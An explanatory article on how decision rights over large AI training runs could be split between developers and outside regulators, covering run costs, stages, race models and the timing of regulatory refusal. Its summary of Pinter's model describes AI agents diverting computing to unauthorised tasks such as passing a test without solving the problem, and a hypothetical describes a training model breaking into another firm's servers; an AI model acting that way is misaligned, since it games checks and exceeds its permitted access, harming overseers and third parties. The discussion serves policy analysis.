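# Who decides on large AI training runs: dividing decision rights between developers and outside regulators

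## What a large training run costs and which decisions it contains

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months, and few companies can afford them. The company that proposes, pays for and carries out a run, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is its developer. For most of the field's history, the developer alone decided whether to begin a run, how large to make it, when to halt it and what to do with the result. Because a capable model can harm people who have no stake in the developer and no say in its plans, governments, researchers and some developers have proposed that a regulator, a court or an independent board should share in these decisions.

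Whether it works well to divide decision rights between a developer and an outside regulator depends a good deal on when the developer can no longer recover the money it has spent, and on which decision the regulator makes.

### What one run costs

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a public dataset of models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the dataset to need more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The true number may be higher, because the dataset covers only announced models whose computation Epoch can estimate.

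To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a short formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for the main phase of training, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and a chip (Nvidia's H800) with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Under those assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 80 to 190 million chip-hours and costs $120 million to $560 million. It would last between five and eleven weeks on 100,000 chips. Newer chips would change these numbers, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, but the order of magnitude agrees with the most recent published estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*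 charts Epoch's cost data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, with substantial uncertainty.

That estimate counts only the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up, and it excludes salaries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), an earlier Epoch AI paper, split the full development cost of frontier models into hardware (47–67%), research staff (29–49%) and energy (2–6%). Staff can therefore cost from about two-fifths as much as the hardware to about the same amount. The paper forecast runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. It also cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024. Public estimates remain below that figure, perhaps because he was counting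 more than chip time or because outsiders cannot measure the most expensive runs.

Most of the money goes to research computing other than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which the final runs of all its released models took about $500 million, or 9.6%. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found shares of 12.3% and 22.6%. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. If those ratios held for a single model, a developer that spent $500 million on the final run would spend another $1.7 billion to $4.7 billion on other research computing. It is therefore fair to say that the programme leading to a frontier model costs billions of dollars, but that is probably too high for the final run alone.

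Both figures are small beside a developer's total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $500 million run would be about 5% of that quarter's bill. Epoch AI (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for the year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which serves many runs and many customers. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that five big technology companies had capital spending of $230 billion in one quarter, but that total is a very poor guide to the cost of training one model.

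### The stages, and when the money goes

A developer reserves chips and electricity long before using them for training. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic links its mid-2026 results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). By November 2026 its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost none of this is for property that Anthropic could sell. The company spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in half a year, while its signed leases that had not yet begun totaled $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to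 $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Much of that money is a sunk cost that the developer cannot recover if someone refuses or stops the run. For example, Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay the shortfall. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential prospectus, reported that about 80% of $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays that figure and warns that it is not comparable with later totals. Some contracts are easier to end, such as the SpaceXAI agreement, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027. Most of the other exits that Tom's Hardware lists depend on a supplier's failure, such as a breach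 or a missed delivery. The list does not include a regulator's refusal to allow a run, though the full contracts may contain clauses on changes in the law.

Refusing a planned training run need not waste the money already committed to chips. Anthropic uses one pool of chips for training, research and customers, and it says that customers want more than it can supply, so a refusal would, at present, free chips for paying work. This depends on demand continuing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's obligations with its customers' freedom to leave at any time.

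Once the developer has the chips, research staff carry out small trial runs. They test designs at several scales, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. They decide gradually, through hundreds of minor choices, which design deserves a full-size run. If final runs take 10 to 23% of research computing, then this stage and other exploratory work take the remaining 77 to 90%. (The ratio is a yearly one for whole companies, and some of the exploration serves later models, so it is only a guide for any single model.) The developer can't recover the chip time, but it can apply what it learned to its next model, although Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

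Pre-training is the long main phase, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Of all the steps in the sequence, starting pre-training looks most like a single investment decision, because somebody must fix the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips. That person can use trial runs to forecast performance, since it improves with more parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and more data. A refusal just before pre-training saves all the chip time that the final run would have used, but not the chip time already spent on exploration.

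The developer can then enlarge the run by adding chips or training for longer. It spends the extra money in steps and can use any remaining chip time for something else. A run is only worth continuing for so long. Epoch AI models this limit as an opportunity cost, since chips and methods keep improving and a very long run is outperformed by one that started later. Developers save copies of the model during training, so if a run is halted partway, they still have a partly trained model that they can use or continue training. This limits their financial loss, but it also means that halting a run does not by itself remove the danger.

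In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5 to 20% of peak speed here (their appendix has 1 to 10%), because the model spends much of the time generating answers. A dollar therefore buys fewer operations than in pre-training, so a legal threshold based on operations would capture less of this stage than its cost suggests. The stage also has no natural end, since a developer can return to a finished model months later and train it on new tasks. The choices here are at least as much about which skills to train and what the model may access during training as about money.

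Staff usually have the model before the public does. By then the developer has paid for the run and can get nothing back except the benefit of using the model. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises its findings on three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. That number comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves little weight, but it does show that staff were using the models. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so the cost of a run is a poor guide to its consequences.

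Release is the choice of who outside the company may use the model and with what safeguards. It also brings in the income. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. If a regulator refuses release, the developer loses sales after it has paid for everything else, though it may still use the model internally. A developer can later withdraw a model it runs on its own machines, but not one whose files it has published for download.

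### Four parts of any decision

The decision at each of these stages consists of several acts, which different people can perform. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide the process into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying out the chosen proposals), and monitoring (measuring how the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly). They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

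Fama and Jensen's "Separation of Ownership and Control" (1983) tries to explain why large companies survive although their managers bear little of the loss when things go wrong. It argues that such organisations give management and control of the same decision to different people. Those with detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on propose decisions and carry them out, while a board or a superior ratifies and monitors them. Where a few people do all four, as in a small partnership, they also tend to bear the financial results.

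*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) uses the same division to study a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate finds and proposes projects, while the boss keeps the power to ratify them. Delegation is then a promise to approve the subordinate's proposals, which the boss may be tempted to break.

Neither paper is about AI, so applying them to training runs is an inference. It is fairly natural for the developer's own managers and shareholders, but needs more care for the public, because Fama and Jensen studied only private organisations whose members contract voluntarily, and a bystander harmed by a model has no contract with the developer. If anything, the bystander's position strengthens their point. They expect letting the same people propose and ratify decisions to work when those people bear the results, and a developer that does both for its own runs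 does not bear all of them.

"Control of training" can refer to any of the four parts, so two people can both favour outside control and want quite different things. A government that commissions a model for its own use initiates a run. A regulator whose consent the developer needs ratifies it. A state laboratory that operates the chips implements it. An evaluator who inspects the work monitors it, and may have no power to change anything. METR had this last role at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could publish its main conclusions on risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

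### Powers over a run

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular choice, such as whether pre-training starts on Monday. The holder may be inside the company or may be an outside body, meaning a regulator, court, independent board or evaluator that does not answer to the developer's management for its decisions. The developer's own safety team is not an outside body, however strict it is. A holder may also lack the information it needs to use the right. For example, a regulator that understands a run only through the developer's briefing may end up approving whatever the developer proposes.

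Approval rights and vetoes both concern ratification, but they differ in what happens if the outside body doesn't respond. Under an approval right, the run can't start until the outside body says yes, so a developer must wait even if its chips are ready. Under a veto, the run goes ahead unless the outside body says no. For example, the developer might give 30 days' notice of pre-training and begin on day 31 if it has heard nothing. A regulator too overworked to respond therefore blocks runs under an approval right but lets them through under a veto. A stop order is an instruction to halt a run, or the use of a model, that has already begun, such as an order during reinforcement learning to stop training and disconnect the model from the internet.

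The usual reason for giving any of these powers to an outsider is external harm, the expected damage to other people that the developer does not pay for. This harm can arise before release. For example, if a model practising computer tasks breaks into another firm's servers, any repair costs that the developer does not cover are external harm.

The table sets out the choices stage by stage. Its percentages are rough and come from the few companies with published or estimated figures.

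| Stage | Choice that someone must propose and ratify | Money committed | What the developer can recover after a refusal or stop | What an outsider could monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserving chips and power | How much capacity, for how long, with what exit terms | Years of spending; about 80% of Anthropic's planned total in one earlier prospectus was payable regardless | Use of the chips for customers or other models; cancellable contracts | Contracts, sites, deliveries |
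| 2. Small trial runs | Which designs to test, and which to scale up | With other exploratory work, roughly 77–90% of research computing | Knowledge, while competitors lack it | Research plans, total chip time |
| 3. Starting pre-training | Whether to start, and at what size | Stages 3 to 5 together: roughly 10–23% of research computing | All chip time of the final run | Planned operations, forecast abilities |
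| 4. Enlarging the run | Whether to add chips or time | Added in steps | Unused chip time; a saved, partly trained model | Operations used, results against forecast |
| 5. Reinforcement learning | Which skills to train, and what the model may reach while training | Added in steps, and repeatable later | Unused chip time; the model as it stood before | Tasks, scoring rules, conduct of the model |
| 6. Internal use | Which staff and systems may use the model, and for what | The run is paid for; only running costs remain | Chips set aside for internal use | Access records, incidents, effect on research |
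| 7. Release | Who outside may use it, and with what safeguards | The run is paid for; serving costs begin | Internal use, if still allowed; chips set aside for customers | Test results, misuse, incidents |

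## When a developer left alone invests too much, too little or too riskily

A good division of these powers should lead to better decisions than the developer would make alone. Economists usually compare decisions by adding up everyone's expected gains and subtracting everyone's expected losses, with each gain or loss multiplied by its probability. By that standard, a developer overinvests when it spends more on a run than would be best for everyone overall, and underinvests when it spends less.

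A training run has a size (the money and computation it uses), a riskiness (the chance that it leads to a disaster) and some spending on safety (the money, chips and staff time used to lower that chance). A developer can get one of these right and another wrong. It might train a model of a sensible size but barely test it, or spend heavily on safety but cancel the benefit by training a more dangerous model sooner.

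### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run costs $10 billion and earns the developer $16 billion. It also gives other people $5 billion in benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as the value customers get beyond the price they pay. If the run leads to a disaster, it does $2,000 billion in damage, of which the developer has enough money to pay at most $100 billion. For simplicity, assume the revenue and benefits arrive whether or not the disaster happens.

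If p is the chance of disaster, then in billions of dollars:

developer's expected gain = 16 − 10 − 100p

society's expected gain = 16 + 5 − 10 − 2,000p

Society includes the developer and its customers. The $16 billion counts as a gain to society because customers get at least that much value from what they buy.

| Revenue | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
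|---|---|---|---|
| $16bn | 0.1% | $5.9bn | $9bn |
| $16bn | 0.55% | $5.45bn | 0 |
| $16bn | 1% | $5bn | −$9bn |
| $16bn | 6% | 0 | −$109bn |
| $9bn | 0.1% | −$1.1bn | $2bn |

When the chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to 1%, the developer's gain falls by less than a sixth, while society goes from gaining $9 billion to losing $9 billion. If the chance is between 0.55% and 6%, the developer goes ahead with a run that society would be better off without. The opposite happens in the last row, where revenue is only $9 billion and the developer declines a run that would be worth $2 billion to society.

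With the same numbers, a developer might also make a run too large or spend too little on safety. Suppose the developer could enlarge the $16 billion run at a cost of another $2 billion, and that this would bring in another $3 billion, give others no added benefit and raise the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%. The developer would gain $0.9 billion, but society would lose $1 billion. Or suppose that $1 billion of safety work would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. This would reduce society's expected damage by $18 billion but the developer's by only $0.9 billion, so the developer wouldn't pay for it.

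Adding up expected amounts treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2,000 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion. Many people would pay more than $2 billion to avoid that gamble, and deaths are hard to price. Either consideration would put society's limit below 0.55%.

### Harm that the developer does not pay for

At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected damage is $20 billion, of which the developer would expect to pay $1 billion. The other $19 billion is external harm, which arises in this example only because the developer has limited assets.

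*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay what a court might award, and suggests that other distortions matter more. This finding is plausible for damage in the billions but less reassuring for a $2 trillion disaster. A big developer can also escape paying for smaller harms if nobody can prove that it caused them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about diffuse, delayed or hard-to-trace harms, which give companies less reason to invest in safety.

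Making the developer pay for all the harm would not fully align its choices with society's either. If it owed the whole $2,000 billion and could pay, it would break even at a 0.3% chance of disaster. It would decline runs with a chance between 0.3% and 0.55%, which society would want, because it would pay for all the harm but not collect the $5 billion that goes to others.

Firms can also install too much AI computing capacity in total when they don't pay for the harm it causes. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models many small firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem, and a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as the total diverted across the economy rises. Each owner treats the probability of that loss as fixed, because one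 firm's capacity hardly changes it. In a single-sector economy, under conditions the paper sets out, the firms together install too much capacity, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. Applying this result to training runs is an inference, because Pinter's firms use AI rather than train it, but a developer deciding on a run has a similar reason to ignore risks it shares with everyone else.

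The size of this effect is very uncertain. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion and little extra danger from the shared risk. These answers are weak evidence, but they don't point to severe overinvestment.

### Benefits that the developer cannot collect

The last row of the table shows how a developer can invest too little. The developer declines the $9 billion run because it would lose $1.1 billion, although other people would gain $5 billion. It would go ahead if it could collect a little over a fifth of their gain.

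A developer may be unable to capture the full value of a training run. Customers who would have paid more keep the difference. Competitors can cheaply copy the methods that worked, as Denain and Wu noted, and then compete with the developer that paid for the exploration. A model may also help scientists make discoveries that the developer can't charge for. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) states the general logic formally for tests of AI ability: under standard assumptions about costs and benefits, a producer who captures only a fraction of the social value of its work will stop investing before society would want it to. The same reasoning applies to a safe training run.

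This argument can hold even though developers already spend billions. Their spending shows that they expect large private returns, but the returns to everyone else could be larger still. Lost runs are also easy to overlook, since nobody sees the treatment or software that a model would have produced. Yet declining five runs like the one in the last row would cost society $10 billion, slightly more than going ahead with one run at a 1% chance of disaster.

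Underinvestment can occur even where AI computing is dangerous. Pinter gives a numerical example with two sectors, software and consumer devices, whose products the economy combines. Adding AI capacity in the device sector increases diversion there, but it also makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for the AI agents in software, so they divert less. Total diversion falls, which means the market had invested too little in devices. This is a single constructed example, and the effect disappears when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. But it shows that cutting computing everywhere does not necessarily make people safer.

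### Rivalry

Competition can lead to overinvestment even when no disaster is possible, because part of what a developer earns may be sales taken from its rivals. If $8 billion of the $16 billion in the example came from rivals' profits, the developer would still gain $5.9 billion at a 0.1% chance of disaster, but society would gain only $1 billion. Society would break even at a 0.15% chance of disaster.

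Competition can also make a run more dangerous. The best-known model of how this happens is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the race proceeds as follows:

1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number µ. A large µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
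2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins and builds its AI.
4. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

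Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is short. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Safety stops falling when the two effects are equal:

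s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If µ, the importance of skill, is at least e × n, the level of enmity times the number of teams, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them and falls as skill matters more.

The calculation is different when the teams know more. If each team knows its own capability, weak teams take large risks because that is their only hope of winning. If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Setting µ = 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

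| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak team is less likely to win. With µ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

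The model leaves out most of what an investor or a regulator would decide. In it, nobody chooses the size of a run, safety slows a team down but costs no money, and there is no one outside the race. Each team also chooses only once and can't react to what the others do.

That last assumption matters for the finding about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a disaster that would end their profits. When the hazard is low, racing by both firms is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from level positions is not. The reverse is true when the hazard is high, and in between either can happen. In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead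 before its rival notices and responds. The finding by Armstrong and his co-authors is therefore a reason to worry about information only where developers can't use it to respond to each other. Real developers can, at least to some extent, so the finding is a poor argument for secrecy.

Fudenberg and Koh find that fear of a shared disaster can make rivals careful when the hazard is high. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of who deploys first, the leader and the follower face the same expected loss from ruin, so it cancels out when they compare the two positions. Going first is then attractive even if both would be ruined. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but raised a player's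 own chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. The game did not include harm to outsiders, and its players were not running AI companies.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard of catastrophe before an AI lab accepts it. In the model, each of three labs chooses how much of its computing to devote to research while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human scientists. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, which only compensates for waiting. For a racing lab it is about 8.3%: 0.25% for waiting, 0.5% because two-thirds of the hazard it adds falls on the other labs,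 and 7.5% for the prize.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule extends the time to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% are inputs from another group's scenario, and Gan set how strongly the prize attracts labs so that they would race at the assumed speed. The common rule would also leave only 0.06% of computing for research, which is hard to take literally. The direction of the effect is more credible. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, so it matters a good deal whether a regulator can reach all the rivals.

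Even the common rule is not the best outcome for society, because Gan leaves out benefits to customers, which would favour going faster, and losses to people outside the labs, which would favour going slower. The value of delay also depends on researchers learning about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay would only lengthen the time spent with dangerous models, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

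### Spending on safety

More competition does not always reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to at least two competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider chooses how much safety training to pay for and bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms then decide whether to add their own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice, cost the firms money. More safety training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns, and a firm's own data helps it more than the provider's does.

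The competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer model lowers a firm's costs and wins it customers from its competitors, but those gains cancel out across the industry. The firms can also spend more than would be best for firms and customers together, but only if there are at least three firms with fairly similar products. The provider may spend too little, because its work helps every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the value. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone.

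Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum level of safety never reduces safety spending but does lower profits, and that a strict minimum can make firms refuse to use the model or drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement and safety training that never makes a model less useful. The analysis covers ordinary errors that more data can fix and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, the reason most people give for controlling training runs. Its main measure of welfare also omits direct harm to consumers. When Tsoy adds that harm, the best level of safety spending can go up or down, because safer models lower costs, and cheaper products get used more, which creates more chances for accidents. Of Tsoy's results, the one about the provider probably applies best to a frontier developer, because it depends on benefits that the developer can't collect.

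Higher safety spending doesn't guarantee a proportionate fall in risk. When Gan raises the share of computing that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by raising research's share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. In Pinter's model, when all firms spend more on checking their AI agents, they push up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. Moving a little money from computing capacity to checking can still help.

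A rule that punishes every risk can also stop developers from taking risks worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) builds on a race model from *To regulate or not* (2019). In the model, two developers race for a large prize. A careful developer spends on safety and moves at speed 1, while a careless one spends nothing on it and moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a disaster that wipes out its own benefits. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

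If both developers are careless, they reach prizes s times as fast but keep them only if no disaster happens. The pair therefore does better by being careless if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer also beats a careful one to the prize, so carelessness spreads whenever the chance is below 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, these limits are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers take risks and the pair is better off as a result. Between 33% and 78%, developers take risks although both would do better by being careful. Above 78%, they are careful without outside pressure.

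Sanctions are useful only in the middle range of risk. In Han and colleagues' model, an effective sanction that slows down every careless developer, whatever the level of risk, also makes developers careful when the risk is below 33%, where caution leaves the pair worse off. They call this over-regulation. It is hard to avoid because a regulator may not know the true risk until a technology is in wide use. They propose letting developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and sanctioning only those who break the promise. Developers who make the promise keep it only with others who have also made it. In the simulations, this scheme preserves risk-taking below 33% and reduces it in the middle range.

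The 33% limit is so high because nobody outside the race gets hurt. If a disaster also cost other people 125 times the prize (for example, $2,000 billion against a prize of $16 billion), the same comparison would give a limit of about 0.3%. Developers who declined to promise anything would then be free to take risks that fall mostly on other people. The argument for leaving developers alone is much stronger for runs whose failure would harm only the developer.

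## Choosing when the outside body decides: before or after the money is spent

A developer refused permission before it has spent anything loses only the cost of asking, but one refused after most of the money is spent loses that money too. A developer that fears a late refusal may therefore decline a run that society would want. Economists call this loss of investment hold-up. They developed the theory for contracts between private firms, so applying it to training runs is an inference.

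### Why someone ends up with the last word

Hold-up arises because two parties can't settle everything in advance. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, gives several reasons why long-term contracts have gaps. The parties can't foresee every event that will require a change of plan. Even when they can, the right response may become clear only when the event happens. They may also disagree afterwards about what happened, and each has a reason to describe it to its own advantage. An agreement between a developer and a regulator before a training run would have all these problems. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that nobody knows what a system will be able to do until it has been trained.

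Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, use the term residual control for the right to decide everything about an asset that its owner has not signed away by contract. Suppose a publisher and a printer agree on a number of copies. The book sells well, and the publisher wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the printing press decides whether it happens, and can use that power to charge more.

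Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, show how much money this can put at risk. A printer installs a press for a publisher who promises $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 a day to operate, so the printer just breaks even. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can find an excuse to pay barely more than $3,500, and the printer does best to accept. A printer who foresees this will choose a less specialised investment. Klein and his co-authors add in a footnote that investors face the same danger from unpredictable governments.

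The loss grows with the number of people who can say no. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef who can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would make a yacht trip worth 240 more to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later agree on a split with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal share is 80, less than the chef would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper, so he splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and learns the cuisine because his share is now 120.

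Giving control to one party takes it from another, so Grossman and Hart would give it to the party whose investment matters more. They also explain that the party with control can't promise to intervene only when it is useful, because residual control covers exactly the matters that nobody could specify beforehand. A regulator with a general power to stop training runs would have the same difficulty making that promise.

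Their model assumes that the parties renegotiate at no cost once the facts are known, which fits regulation badly. Under that assumption, the parties always complete a worthwhile project, and the only damage is to the investment made earlier. But a developer can't lawfully pay a regulator to change its mind, so a mistaken refusal may stand. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson separates theories of this kind, which concentrate on incentives set beforehand, from his own work on how parties manage their dealings afterwards.

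### A two-stage model

The basic result takes only a few lines. In the first stage a developer spends I, which it can't recover. In the second stage the work is worth v(I), and an outside party with control lets the developer keep a share b of it. The developer chooses I to maximise

b × v(I) − I

The developer adds money until the last dollar returns only a dollar to it. This happens when b × v′(I) = 1, where b is the developer's share of the value and v′(I) is the extra value from one more dollar. The two parties together would do best at v′(I) = 1, so if extra spending has diminishing returns, a developer whose share is below 1 invests too little.

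For example, let v(I) = 8√I, in billions of dollars. A developer that keeps everything spends $16 billion, and the joint gain is 32 − 16 = $16 billion. A developer that expects to keep half spends $4 billion, and the joint gain is 16 − 4 = $12 billion.

A regulator seldom takes a share of the revenue, but a chance of refusal has the same effect on investment. If the regulator refuses with probability r, and refusal makes the work worthless, the developer maximises (1 − r) × v(I) − I. A 50% chance of refusal therefore discourages investment as much as losing half the return. Costly conditions that a regulator adds late, such as months of extra tests, also discourage investment because they take away part of the return.

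In the model, the bargain harms no one outside it, so less investment is always a loss. But if a training run would harm outsiders, discouraging it can be good.

### Refusal before and after $6 billion

The hypothetical training run from the previous section illustrates the difference. It costs $10 billion, the top of the $1 billion to $10 billion range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects for the next generation of models. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, the developer expects to gain $5.9 billion and society $9 billion.

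Suppose the developer must spend $6 billion before the regulator decides, and spends the other $4 billion only if the answer is yes. In billions of dollars, its expected gain is

(1 − r) × 5.9 − r × 6

This is positive if r is below 5.9 ÷ 11.9, or about 49.6%. If the regulator decides first and an application costs $0.2 billion, the expected gain is

(1 − r) × 5.9 − 0.2

If the outside body decides before the money is spent, the developer applies unless it expects refusal more than about 96.6% of the time. A developer that expects refusal 60% of the time would therefore apply, but it wouldn't if the decision came after the spending.

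Several bodies with the power to refuse after the money is spent can together deter a training run that none would deter alone. If two bodies each independently refuse 30% of the time, the chance that at least one refuses is 51%, just over the limit.

To decide before the money is spent, the outside body has to decide well before pre-training, because by the time pre-training starts the developer has already reserved its chips and paid for the trial runs.

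A regulator that knew the risk and counted everyone's gains would approve a run as safe as this one. A developer still has reason to fear refusal if the regulator might misjudge the risk, expects blame for disasters but no credit for benefits, or might use the developer's weak position to extract concessions.

Even correct refusals can deter a worthwhile run. Suppose there is a probability q that tests, after the $6 billion has gone, will show a 2% chance of disaster instead of 0.1%. Finishing would then cost society an expected $23 billion, so the regulator should stop the run. Society would still want the developer to start if

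(1 − q) × 9 − q × 6 > 0

which holds for q below 60%. The developer starts only if q is below 49.6%. It bears the whole $6 billion loss when the run stops, but doesn't collect the $5 billion in benefits to others when the run succeeds.

### When spent money forces approval

A late decision can also let through a run that should never have begun. At a 0.8% chance of disaster, the expected damage is $16 billion, and society loses $5 billion if the run goes ahead:

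16 + 5 − 10 − 16 = −5

Once the developer has spent $6 billion, nobody can get that money back, so the regulator should compare only what lies ahead. Finishing costs $4 billion more:

16 + 5 − 4 − 16 = 1

Finishing the run is worth $1 billion to society, so even a well-meaning regulator approves it. The regulator is right to ignore the money already spent, so this isn't the sunk cost fallacy. The developer, which expects to gain $5.2 billion from the whole run, can count on that approval.

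| Chance of disaster | Society's gain if the run starts | Society's gain from finishing after $6bn has gone | Late decision by a well-meaning regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9bn | $15bn | Approve, rightly |
| 0.55% | 0 | $6bn | Approve |
| 0.8% | −$5bn | $1bn | Approve a run that should not have started |
| 0.85% | −$6bn | 0 | Indifferent |
| 1% | −$9bn | −$3bn | Refuse |

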